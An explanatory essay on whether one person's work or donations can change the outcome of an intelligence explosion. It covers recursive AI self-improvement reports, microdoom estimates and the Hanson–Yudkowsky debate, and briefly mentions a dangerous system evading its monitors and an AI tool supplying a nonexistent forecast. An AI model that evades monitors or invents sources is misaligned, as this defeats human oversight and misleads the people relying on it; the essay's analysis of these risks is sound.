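# Whether one person can affect the outcome of an intelligence explosion, and whether to work on it or fund it

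## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement speeds up the next, so that progress becomes very fast. People who expect one disagree about how it would end. Machines far more capable than humans might bring great wealth and cures for most diseases. They might also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety is research, policy and other work that aims to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe.

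From the start, people in this field have asked the public to work on the problem or fund it. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the first to do so. Much larger funders have appeared since, including Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

Anyone asked to work on AI safety or fund it has to settle whether one person's contribution changes the outcome at all, and whether that contribution should be labour or money. Someone who believes that one career lowers the risk by only a minute amount may still want to know whether a donation would lower it more, since the choice depends only on which has the larger effect. If neither has any effect, there is nothing to compare, and the person may as well choose a job on other grounds. The answer to the first question can also differ for labour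 and money. Where a rich foundation already funds every promising project, one more researcher might matter even if one more donation might not. Knowing that AI safety work does good as a whole does little to settle whether one person matters, because several thousand people can make a large difference together even if the work would go on much the same without any one of them.

### From Good's argument to AI research in 2026

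The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design machines better than itself, those could design better ones again, and an intelligence explosion would follow. He expected people to need no further inventions after the first such machine, so long as it was willing to explain how to control it.

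This argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. Each generation might be harder to improve than the last, in which case progress would continue without exploding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, adopted the idea of a feedback loop and added that a mind able to rewrite itself precisely would tend to keep its original goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. If so, the future may depend on the goals of whichever mind first becomes clever enough to improve itself.

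AI systems in late 2026 already do part of the work of building their successors, though they do not meet Good's definition. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 that AI agents write and run code and carry out experiments, while people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of this process, with no human intervention.

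The most detailed outside measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent about 11 weeks on internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed employees. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on standard capability tests (benchmarks) had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Outsiders cannot check that share. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was released on 5 November.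 METR also warned that the acceleration might hold only for well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Doubling the rate of progress is not yet an explosion. If the rate doubled and then stayed constant, ten years of progress at the old pace would take five years. If it rose instead to two, four and then eight times the old pace in successive years, the same progress would take two and a half. METR's researchers saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. They also understood that AI could not yet handle the most important parts of training a model by itself.

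OpenAI estimated in a report of 18 November that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from a change in the tasks that researchers hand over. Its pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind their work on GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant. People still contribute ideas and judgement, but it is uncertain how long they will, and an AI system able to do a researcher's job would change what that researcher can contribute.

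### An engineer with two offers

Most of the remaining terms come from economics and from the advice that effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their time and money, give one another about careers. One case will serve for all of them. A software engineer can join an AI safety team or stay in industry and donate. In 2026 an organisation called Neolithic advertised a post in San Francisco, building tools for AI safety researchers, at $180,000 or more on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, an online list of jobs. Suppose that the engineer could take a post like this one, or could earn $400,000 at an ordinary software company and give away $150,000 a year. (The industry figures are invented, and so are the numbers in the rest of the example.)

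Joining the team would be direct work, or working on the problem as a researcher, engineer, policy worker, founder, manager or grantmaker. A grantmaker finds, checks and chooses the projects that a donor's money supports. Staying in industry to donate would be earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to give away much of the income. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists AI safety research among its AI-focused career paths and earning to give among its "other top paths". Some people could do both. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* also listed a technical safety post in London with pay bands from £100,000 to £290,000, and someone near the top of that range could do the work and donate as well.

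Suppose the nine engineers already on the safety team find 108 serious faults a year in the software that monitors AI agents, or 12 each. A tenth engineer would raise the total to 118, because the other nine have already found the easier faults. The tenth engineer's marginal effect, meaning what one more person adds to those already there, is 10 faults, which is less than the average of 12. Likewise, the next $150,000 of funding may buy less than the last. A tenth person may also add more than the average, for example by turning out to be the team's first good manager. A field is talent-constrained if it would gain more from extra suitable people than from extra money, and funding-constrained if the opposite is true.

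The figure of 10 leaves out whoever else might have taken the job. A counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If the engineer declines and the team hires a runner-up who would add 7 faults, the engineer's counterfactual effect is 3. If the post stays empty, it is 10. With a 30 per cent chance of that, the expected effect is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 faults a year, about half the 10 that the engineer's manager would see.

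Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same job or made the same donation, accounts for the gap between 10 and 5.1. People disagree about how wide the gap usually is. According to *counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the next-best candidate would in most situations have done the job, probably with similar values and skills. 80,000 Hours once went further, at times suggesting that a person's direct effect in a job is typically near zero, but it apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Replaceability means only that the true effect is smaller than the visible one, and the difference may be modest. Employers often say that they struggle to hire, and the top candidate is often a much better fit than the next. The runner-up is also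 free to do useful work elsewhere, which adds to the effect of the engineer's decision. Employers' statements are thin evidence, but they are enough to rule out treating the effect as zero by default. The effect can also be negative, if the engineer does the job worse than the runner-up would have done.

Donations look harder to replace. By 80,000 Hours' reasoning, the engineer's $150,000 would very likely not have gone to charity otherwise, because few people give away 30 per cent or more of their income. But the project it pays for might have been funded anyway. If Coefficient Giving would have funded it, the engineer's gift frees that money for the next project on Coefficient Giving's list, and the gift's counterfactual effect is whatever that next project achieves. 80,000 Hours considered replaceability a relatively weak argument for earning to give, and rejected it as an excuse for doing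 harm. An engineer who earns a high salary at a company racing to build more powerful AI cannot dismiss the harm because somebody else would do the job. Even if that halved the harm attributable to the engineer, a large harm would still be large after halving.

Comparative advantage means being better at one option than at another, relative to the other people who could take either. Suppose the runner-up could donate only $20,000 a year by staying in industry. If the engineer joins the safety team and the runner-up stays in industry, together they find 10 faults and donate $20,000. If they swap, they find 7 faults and donate $150,000. The engineer is better at both jobs but has a comparative advantage in earning, and the swap is an improvement unless three faults are worth more than $130,000. 80,000 Hours counted this among the stronger reasons for some people to earn to give. Applying it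 requires an exchange rate between labour and money, and much of the disagreement over which to give is about that rate.

### What a meaningful effect could be

In the most demanding sense, a person has a meaningful effect only if they prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The engineer would do this by finding the one fault that would have let a dangerous system evade its monitors. Yudkowsky's claim about the first self-improving mind illustrates this sense, since the few people who set that mind's goals might determine everything that followed.

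A person can also slightly change the probability of the outcome. These changes are measured in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Averting one microdoom would lower a risk of 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent, for example. Nobody could observe the change, because we can't rerun history to compare, so every claim to have made one rests on an estimate.

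Changing the timing of an intelligence explosion is another kind of effect, and people have disagreed about whether sooner or later is better. Good wrote in his opening sentence that the "survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Scripps News reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Small acts might change the timing too. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that the details could help others go faster. By the same logic, an engineer on a safety team who publishes a way to make AI agents more reliable might bring the explosion closer.

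Finally, a person might change who controls the outcome, whether that is a company, a government, the wider public, or the machines themselves. An engineer who stops a thief from copying an advanced model affects who has it, even if the chance of extinction stays the same.

Those who say that one person can matter mostly mean that one person can cause a small shift in probability, and they treat timing and control as ways this could happen. Their critics mostly deny that one person can decide the outcome, since companies and governments would build much the same systems without any particular person. These two claims are compatible. The sharper disagreement is with critics who also doubt the small shift, because they think nobody can tell whether a given act raises or lowers the risk. People who argue over labour and money generally assume that the small shift is possible and compare how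 large a shift each would produce.

### The four positions

Two positions concern whether one contribution matters and two concern the form it should take, so a person can hold one from each pair.

- One person can change the outcome, at least by making a catastrophe slightly less likely.
- One person cannot change the outcome, or cannot know whether the change is for the better.
- A person who is able to do the work should do it directly.
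- A person should earn money and pay for others to do the work.

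## The case that one person can change the outcome

People who think one person can matter usually argue from leverage. An intelligence explosion would affect everyone alive and everyone who might live later. Few people work on making it go well, and some of what they achieve would last. So even a very small cut in the probability of catastrophe could be worth a career. This reasoning involves multiplying several factors, so if any of them is close to zero, the result is much smaller, however large the stakes.

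### Large stakes, few people and lasting effects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ human lives, even without space colonisation or software minds. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* quotes his conclusion that lowering the risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" would be worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. The calculation is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives, for a reduction of a hundredth of a microdoom. The paper argues that people have inflated such values.

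Even someone who gives no weight to future generations could value a tiny reduction in risk very highly. About 8 billion people are alive, so averting one microdoom saves 8,000 of them in expectation. The charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends can save a life for roughly $5,000, so saving 8,000 lives that way would cost about $40 million. The charity figure has better evidence behind it, though, because GiveWell looks for the kind of evidence that randomised trials provide, and no trial can show that a career averted a microdoom.

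By any count, few people work on the problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work such as governance and advocacy. One commenter replied that the count left out dozens of organisations. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched online profiles and other public sources. It identified 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. xAI did not reply, and the other three companies called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own. Even if the true number were three times as high, about nine in ten employees would be working on something other than safety.

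Because of diminishing returns, one more person usually adds more to a small field than to a large one, as in the earlier example of the safety team. Someone who joins a field of 300 people can expect to find more of the most useful tasks undone than someone who joins a field of 1,500.

The claim that effects last is easiest to defend for extinction, which is permanent by definition. It also holds if Yudkowsky is right that a self-improving mind would keep its original goals. The claim is weaker for ordinary research, since most papers have little influence after a few years and someone else might have produced the same result later. Suppose a researcher discovers a way to detect deception in AI systems two years before anyone else would have. The discovery has a lasting effect if a dangerous system appears within those two years, or if having the method early changes how companies build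 later systems. Otherwise, the world soon ends up where it would have been without the early discovery.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, distinguished the probability of catastrophe from the probability that a particular person averts it. Catastrophe could be as likely as not while one person's chance of preventing it was negligible, so a high risk alone doesn't show that one person can change the outcome. But Thornley thought one person's chance was high enough, because the outcome is still so unsettled.

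People routinely take precautions against events they will probably never see. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash at no more than about one in a million flights, and most people still admire a pilot who practises for it. A small probability is therefore no reason to dismiss a precaution. But airlines can check which precautions work because they make millions of flights a year, whereas an intelligence explosion might happen only once.

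### A small team that builds the decisive system

In the earliest version of the argument, one person could do much more than slightly change the odds. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described how a small group could start an intelligence explosion by writing a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human at first but able to redesign itself. Yudkowsky called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity. He wanted the project finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought the AI had to come before nanotechnology, which he expected to make possible a war that would kill everyone.

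The Singularity Institute planned to start with only one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff once it had a major sponsor or grants. Yudkowsky expected $100,000 to $1 million to support one or two projects, with himself as a developer on one of them. Around $10 million would pay for development teams and professional writers, and with $100 million to $1 billion the Institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He thought at first that a mind was too complex for any single project, so he counted on open-source volunteers and a new industry around the software. In a note added after the Institute's founding in July 2000, he dropped much of this and wrote that a private research team might be able to design the seed AI with fewer resources than he had assumed.

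An example with invented numbers shows how much one person could matter under such a plan. Suppose a team of ten has a 1 per cent chance of building the first seed AI, that its success would prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe, and that it would fail without its chief designer. The designer then averts 10,000 microdooms. If the team would also fail without its only large donor, the donor averts the same 10,000. The two effects can't be added together, because neither person's contribution would help without the other's.

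*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes the people who would join such an effort as Singularitarians, who must act to make the Singularity more likely, not merely expect it. If all the others died in an accident, the last one would carry on alone. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to write an AI. Alice gives Bob a million dollars and Bob hires Carol. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because all three are pursuing the same goal for themselves and using one another to reach it. The project needs both money and labour, and the example does not rank one above the other.

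In these texts, Yudkowsky urged people to help create the Singularity, whereas much of the later case for AI safety is about preventing harm from systems that somebody else builds. He argued that creating it as fast as possible was humanity's best chance of survival, and he opposed attempts to suppress dangerous technologies while others were developing them. He also thought that whoever knew most about the seed AI should decide how to program it, and he wanted to protect the engineers from interference by their own board of directors. An engineer in that position could do enormous good or harm.

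The target date of 2010 passed without a seed AI. The AI systems that now help build their successors came from companies with thousands of employees, which counts against the idea that a couple of dozen people could do the whole job. A few people inside such a company might still play a decisive role, but they would depend on colleagues, computers and investors on a scale that wasn't part of the plan.

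### What one more person adds

The later form of the argument is about how much one more person joining an existing field would lower the risk. In 2023 Nikola Jurkovic built three simple models to estimate this, which he called "extremely naive". He assumed that the existential risk from AI was above 20 per cent. The models show how to turn a large total effect into a number for one person.

One model assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points. Going from 350 people to 700 helps as much as going from 700 to 1,400, although the second step takes twice as many recruits. The model needs three inputs:

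- N, the number of people now in the field, which Jurkovic set at 350;
- M, an ideal number of people, which he set at 100,000;
- R, the total reduction in risk at the ideal size, which he set at 20 percentage points, or 0.2.

If a single person achieves nothing and M people achieve R, then N people achieve R × ln(N) / ln(M), where ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting the total for N people from the total for N + 1 gives the effect of one more:

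R × ln((N + 1)/N) / ln(M)

With Jurkovic's inputs, this is 0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.2 × 0.002853 / 11.51, or about 0.0000496. He gave the result as 49 microdooms. Each microdoom corresponds to 8,000 living people, so the 351st person would save nearly 400,000 lives in expectation.

The field has since grown, so 49 is out of date even if the model is right. The table changes the number of people and keeps M and R the same. The row for 1,100 uses the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and the row for 3,000 is included in case that count is much too low.

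| People in the field | Total reduction in risk (percentage points) | Average per person (microdooms) | Effect of one more person (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 | 291 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 120 | 17 |
| 1,100 | 12.2 | 111 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 13.9 | 46 | 6 |

The effect of one more person is roughly R / (N × ln(M)), where N is the current size of the field, M is its ideal size, and R is how much risk a field of the ideal size would remove. Tripling the current field therefore cuts the effect to about a third. The ideal size matters much less, since raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the original 50 microdooms only to about 35. R matters as much as the current size of the field, because halving R halves the answer. People can roughly count the field, but nobody has measured how much risk 100,000 workers would remove, and there is no comparable way to find out.

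The logarithmic curve also has the strange implication that the first 350 people had already lowered the risk by about 10 points, and that nearly 100,000 more would lower it by only another 10. Anyone who doubts that 350 people had achieved that much by 2023 also has reason to doubt the 50 microdooms, because both figures come from the same curve.

In Jurkovic's linear model, every recruit is equally useful. If growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, each of the 9,650 recruits averts 0.1/9,650, or about 10 microdooms. Someone who joins in 2026 therefore averts as much risk as someone who joined in 2023, provided the field is still below 10,000. Under the logarithmic model, later recruits avert less.

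These figures all refer to the total risk over humanity's future, which can cause confusion between people who agree about the near term. Suppose two people expect a project to lower the risk this decade by the same amount, but one thinks the danger will end with the decade and the other expects similar dangers for centuries. The second person should count fewer microdooms, because even if humanity survives this decade, it may well be lost later.

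### Why the average is misleading

Jurkovic's remaining model accounts for differences between people. It assumes that the 350 current workers together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and that their effects follow a Pareto distribution in which a tenth of them account for nine-tenths of the reduction. In this model, the median worker averts 31 microdooms and a worker at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is 286, more than nine in ten workers achieve, because a few people have very large effects.

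The mean of 286 is the total divided by the headcount (0.1/350 = 0.000286), so it is the average effect of the people already in the field. Estimating the effect of a 351st person requires knowing how the total changes as the field grows, which the Pareto model doesn't show because it divides up a fixed total.

Under logarithmic returns, the average effect of N people is R × ln(N) / (N × ln(M)). The effect of one more person is close to R / (N × ln(M)), because ln(1 + 1/N) is about 1/N when N is large. The marginal effect is therefore about the average effect divided by ln(N). For a field of 350, ln(N) is 5.86, so the average worker's 286 microdooms become about 49 for the next one. With this correction, the two models give almost the same answer, because one assumed a total reduction of 10 percentage points and the other implied it.

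Jordan Taylor's 2022 estimate needed the same correction. Taylor compared the value of a career in AI safety under a range of opinions, some quite sceptical. Where safety work was plausibly important, he gave researchers as a group a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster if AI systems would otherwise have had the wrong goals, and divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter pointed out that this gives an average per researcher, and that 500 people would probably have far more than half the chance of 1,000. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of the total work done so far removes 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining risk, and expected the results to be similar but a bit smaller.

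Taylor added a correction that depends on how much of the field's effect would remain if the field were half its size. Suppose that 1,000 people together have a 10 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe, an average of 100 in a million each.

- If half the people would have half the effect, the next person also adds 100 in a million.
- If half the people would have 70 per cent of the effect, the next person adds about 38 in a million. (This assumes, as Taylor did, that each recruit's contribution shrinks by a constant proportion.)
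- If returns are logarithmic from the first person onwards, half the people would have 90 per cent of the effect, and the next person adds about 14 in a million.

Dividing by ln(N) is a strong assumption, because it implies that the field could lose half its members and keep nine-tenths of its effect. If the first 100 people achieved nothing and logarithmic returns began only after them, the next person would add about 43 in a million. The correction could even go the other way. Another reply to Taylor observed that a brilliant researcher may be unable to make AI safe alone, but a whole organisation around that researcher might succeed. The person who completes such an organisation would add more than the average.

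Taylor argued that someone who knows nothing about their own ability should start from the mean, because a newcomer is like a random draw from the people in the field, and the expected value of a random draw is the mean, even if most draws fall below it. In practice, people learn something about their ability, often before they start. Someone with published research and a place on a leading doctoral programme has grounds for expecting more than someone with neither. Someone who discovers after two years that they are an ordinary researcher should lower their estimate from the mean towards the median, which is about a ninth of the mean in Jurkovic's model.

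Even with these doubts, Taylor concluded that safety work looked enormously valuable unless one was confident that the field would be well staffed, that its work was very unlikely to help, and that humanity would probably go extinct soon anyway. He expected slower AI progress than was usual at the time, giving about a 20 per cent chance that a system would be better than very capable people at most economically useful tasks within 20 years, so his argument depends less on short timelines. But when he considered future generations, much of the value came from how many people might one day live, which has no bearing on whether one more researcher lowers the risk.

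### The estimates of 2026

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to find a floor for the value of a safety career by choosing cautious inputs. The calculation multiplies the risk that the career removes by the number of people at stake, and converts the lives saved into donations to GiveWell's charities. Its main inputs were:

- a 0.75 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe;
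- a 5 per cent cut in that risk for each doubling of all the safety research done so far;
- 3.6 years of work between graduation and the arrival of human-level AI, worth 1.7 years of an average researcher's output, out of about 15,000 researcher-years for the whole field;
- a 30 per cent allowance for the work that nobody else would have done;
- 90 billion people at stake, including future generations weighted by their chance of existing.

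The career was equivalent to $13.6 million in donations, and matching it would require giving GiveWell's charities about $5.1 million each working year. At the student's figure of $4,000 per life, $13.6 million saves 3,400 lives. Dividing 3,400 by 90 billion gives about 0.04 microdooms, far below the minimum of one microdoom that Jurkovic claimed every model gave.

The student later lost confidence in the inputs. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the group had put the risk at 25 per cent, not 0.75 per cent, and that the cited January 2026 forecast of when human-level AI would arrive did not exist. The student had used an AI model to find sources and thought other numbers were probably wrong too. In May 2026 the student endorsed the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The estimate of the career's value is proportional to the probability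 of catastrophe, so using the group's real figure would multiply it by 33, to about 1.3 microdooms.

That probability affects the result more than any other input. The student's most sceptical setting was 0.38 per cent, which cuts the matching donation to about $2.5 million a year; 25 per cent is 66 times as high. The length of the career matters less. By the student's own productivity figures, working for ten years instead of 3.6 would produce about four times as much research, if the field's total stayed the same. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive would divide the value in lives by 11 and leave the microdooms unchanged.

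The effect of research on the risk is harder to judge, because the student had no measurement of it and took the 5 per cent from a suggestion in an online discussion. Lowering that figure to 3 per cent reportedly reduced the equivalent donation to $1 million a year. A proportional change would have reduced it only to about $3 million, which is another reason to treat the calculator's output with caution. The $5.1 million is also an amount donated to global health. A donor who funded AI safety instead might do as much good as the career for far less, so the figure doesn't show whether it is better to work on AI safety or fund it.

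Another estimate from 2026 concerns the value of an hour of safety work. In its low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or 0.01 microdooms per researcher. In its central case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50 per cent chance of lowering the risk by five points, or 10 microdooms per researcher. A researcher in the low case saves about one life per year of work, slightly fewer than a person could save by giving £3,000 a year to effective charities. A researcher in the central case saves about one life per five minutes of work.

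Measured in years of life saved per year of work, the two cases differ by a factor of about 24,000. The assumed effect of the whole field accounts for a factor of 250, since 50 per cent of five points is 250 times as much as 1 per cent of one point. Having a quarter as many researchers multiplies the result by four, and so does doing the work in a quarter of the time. Having more years of life at stake multiplies it by six. The guess about what the field can do is therefore the largest source of the difference, though the other inputs together account for a factor of nearly 100.

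These figures are also averages. With 2,500 people and logarithmic returns from the first person onwards, the central estimate of 10 microdooms would fall to about 1.3 for one more researcher. This happens to match the student's result with a 25 per cent risk, but that is weak evidence, because different guesses in either calculation would have made the results differ.

Both estimates also assume that safety research helps, although some of it may speed up the development of dangerous systems or give false reassurance. If each doubling of the field had a 90 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected cut would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 per cent. That would hardly change the conclusion, but if harm were as likely as benefit, the expected effect would be zero.

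### One in ten billion

These numbers are hard to interpret without a benchmark. One proposed alongside an earlier online calculator is one in ten billion. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, and together they may have a great deal of influence over the future. If that influence were divided equally, each person's share would be at least one part in ten billion, or 0.0001 microdooms. Someone whose AI safety career was much less likely than that to avert a catastrophe could probably use their influence better elsewhere.

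The calculator uses three inputs: the total existential risk from advanced AI, the percentage of bad outcomes that doubling the safety community would avert, and the size of that community when dangerous systems arrive. If the risk is 10 per cent, a doubling averts 10 per cent of bad outcomes and the community has 10,000 people, each additional person averts 0.1 × 0.1 / 10,000, or one microdoom (a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe). Its makers expected these estimates to be accurate only to within a few orders of magnitude. The calculator divides the effect of a doubling evenly among everyone who joins, so it underestimates the next person's effect if returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, the next person would avert about 1.4 microdooms instead of one.

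Every estimate above clears the benchmark. The 16 microdooms in Jurkovic's updated model amount to 160,000 equal shares. The student's cautious estimate of 0.04 microdooms is nearly 400 shares, and the hourly estimate's low case of 0.01 is 100. Even if that low figure is an average and the next researcher adds only a ninth as much, that researcher still contributes about 11 shares, so any of these estimates could be ten times too high and still clear the benchmark.

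But the benchmark is low. It divides influence equally among everyone alive, including infants and people with no say over their work, so someone who can choose between a safety team and a highly paid software job probably already has more than an equal share. Other careers might pass it too. An engineer who could also help prevent pandemics would need to repeat the calculation for that work, with separate guesses about the size of the risk and how much one more person could reduce it.

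## The case that one person cannot, or cannot know it

Some critics of these estimates think one person's effect is too small to matter, and others think nobody can estimate it well enough to act on. Even people who accept the numbers may refuse to stake a career on a one-in-100,000 chance, or may doubt that the work lowers the risk at all.

### One contribution is too small to matter

In 2011 the science fiction writer Greg Egan said he expected AI research to bring some benefits in the long run, but thought a $100,000 donation would have a negligible effect on how soon they came or how large they were. He did not believe that AI posed an existential threat. If he had to give that sum to charity, he would spend a week or two looking for a tropical medicine research project it could help, and would give it to Médecins Sans Frontières if he found none.

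Someone who disagrees with Egan about the threat may still accept his point about the money. AI progress depends on chips, data and ideas from all over the world, and $100,000 is a tiny share of what people spend on it. But it was a large share of some organisations' budgets. The Singularity Institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), so $100,000 would have paid for more than two months of its work. Whether that work could have mattered depends on whether a small organisation can affect an intelligence explosion.

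The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008, and MIRI later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to make better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and end up able to dominate most industries. He asked what could justify believing that UberTool had even the tiny chance of success that might tempt an investor.

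The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson thought a few key insights were not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

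A small team has much less leverage in a diffuse intelligence explosion, where many companies improve together by copying and supplying one another, than in a local one, which happens inside a single project. Suppose a team of ten has a 20 per cent chance of building the first AI system that improves itself too fast for anyone to catch up. In a local explosion, the winner's design determines what happens to everyone, so the team has a 20 per cent chance of deciding the outcome. In a diffuse explosion, if the result depends on 10,000 improvements and the team makes ten of them, it contributes a thousandth of the total. Even that may overstate its effect, since inventors often reach the same invention at about the same time.

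A local explosion gives an advantage only to people who can tell in advance which team will lead. If 1,000 teams are equally well placed, each has a one-in-1,000 chance of deciding everything, which is worth no more in expectation than a guaranteed thousandth of the influence. In 1968, a donor looking for the team most likely to pull ahead might well have chosen Engelbart's, which never did.

Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks of information and shared standards narrow the gap. He thought leaks were the main reason that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life, where one form seems to have eliminated all the others. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", which is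 how quickly a competitor can use what it produces in its own work. A better AI researcher could help build its successor much more than a better computer mouse helps its designer make the next one.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's models appear to be speeding up its own research, as recursivity would suggest, but OpenAI reports similar progress. On Hanson's account, a single winner becomes more likely if the leading companies keep more of their methods secret, as Anthropic did with its redactions.

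The best reply to Egan is that a negligible share of the total can still be a large amount of good. Giving $100,000 to GiveWell's charities at $5,000 per life saves 20 lives. Since one microdoom corresponds to 8,000 living people, a gift to AI safety would save as many in expectation if it averted 0.0025 microdooms, or one chance in 400 million of doom. Nobody could notice so small an effect on AI, so Egan would think it negligible whether it was this large or zero.

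The reply also doesn't require a local intelligence explosion. If good ideas leak, good safety methods do too, and every developer can use a test that one engineer publishes. But the reply does require some reason to think the gift averts 0.0025 microdooms rather than a thousandth of that.

### The estimates are too rough to act on

Karnofsky, who then co-ran GiveWell, doubted that rough calculations could supply such a reason. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he criticised donors who multiply several guesses together and act on the product. These donors may admit that the result is unreliable, but they take it at face value because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high.

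Karnofsky thought this was a mistake even when the estimate is unbiased. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not as good as one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Exceptional restaurants are rare, and three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is one of them.

A person should therefore begin with a prior, meaning what they would expect before seeing the estimate, and move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the adjusted figure is

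(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where m is the mean of the prior, s is its standard deviation, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The larger the error, the less weight the estimate gets.

Suppose the software engineer from the earlier example expects a career in AI safety to avert about 1 microdoom, with a standard deviation of 4 (these figures are invented). A calculation like the one in the previous section then gives 16. The table shows what the engineer should believe after seeing that result.

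| Estimate (microdooms) | Standard deviation of its error | Weight of prior to estimate | Adjusted figure (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1 to 1 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 to 1 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 to 1 | 1.9 |
| 160 | 160 | 1,600 to 1 | 1.1 |

In the last row, the engineer expects less than before from a claim ten times as large with an error ten times as large. Karnofsky's own example shows the same pattern. With a prior that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X with an error of X gives an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 if X is 1, about 0.1 if X is 10, and about 0.01 if X is 100. He therefore objected to donors who cut a huge estimate by a round percentage and considered that cautious, because a large enough estimate is still large after any fixed percentage cut.

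Two independent estimates of 16, each with an error of 16, would raise the engineer's adjusted figure from 1.9 to 2.7, and ten would raise it to 6.8. But the published estimates for AI safety careers are not independent. Nearly all include a guess about how much the whole field lowers the risk, and if people in the field share an overoptimistic guess, repeating the calculation will not correct it.

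*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, the most detailed reply, points out that the conclusion depends on a prior that treats very effective actions as almost impossible. Under a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean. Yet some actions are known to be far more effective than usual. Vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich countries, and a normal prior might have led a donor to dismiss the evidence for this.

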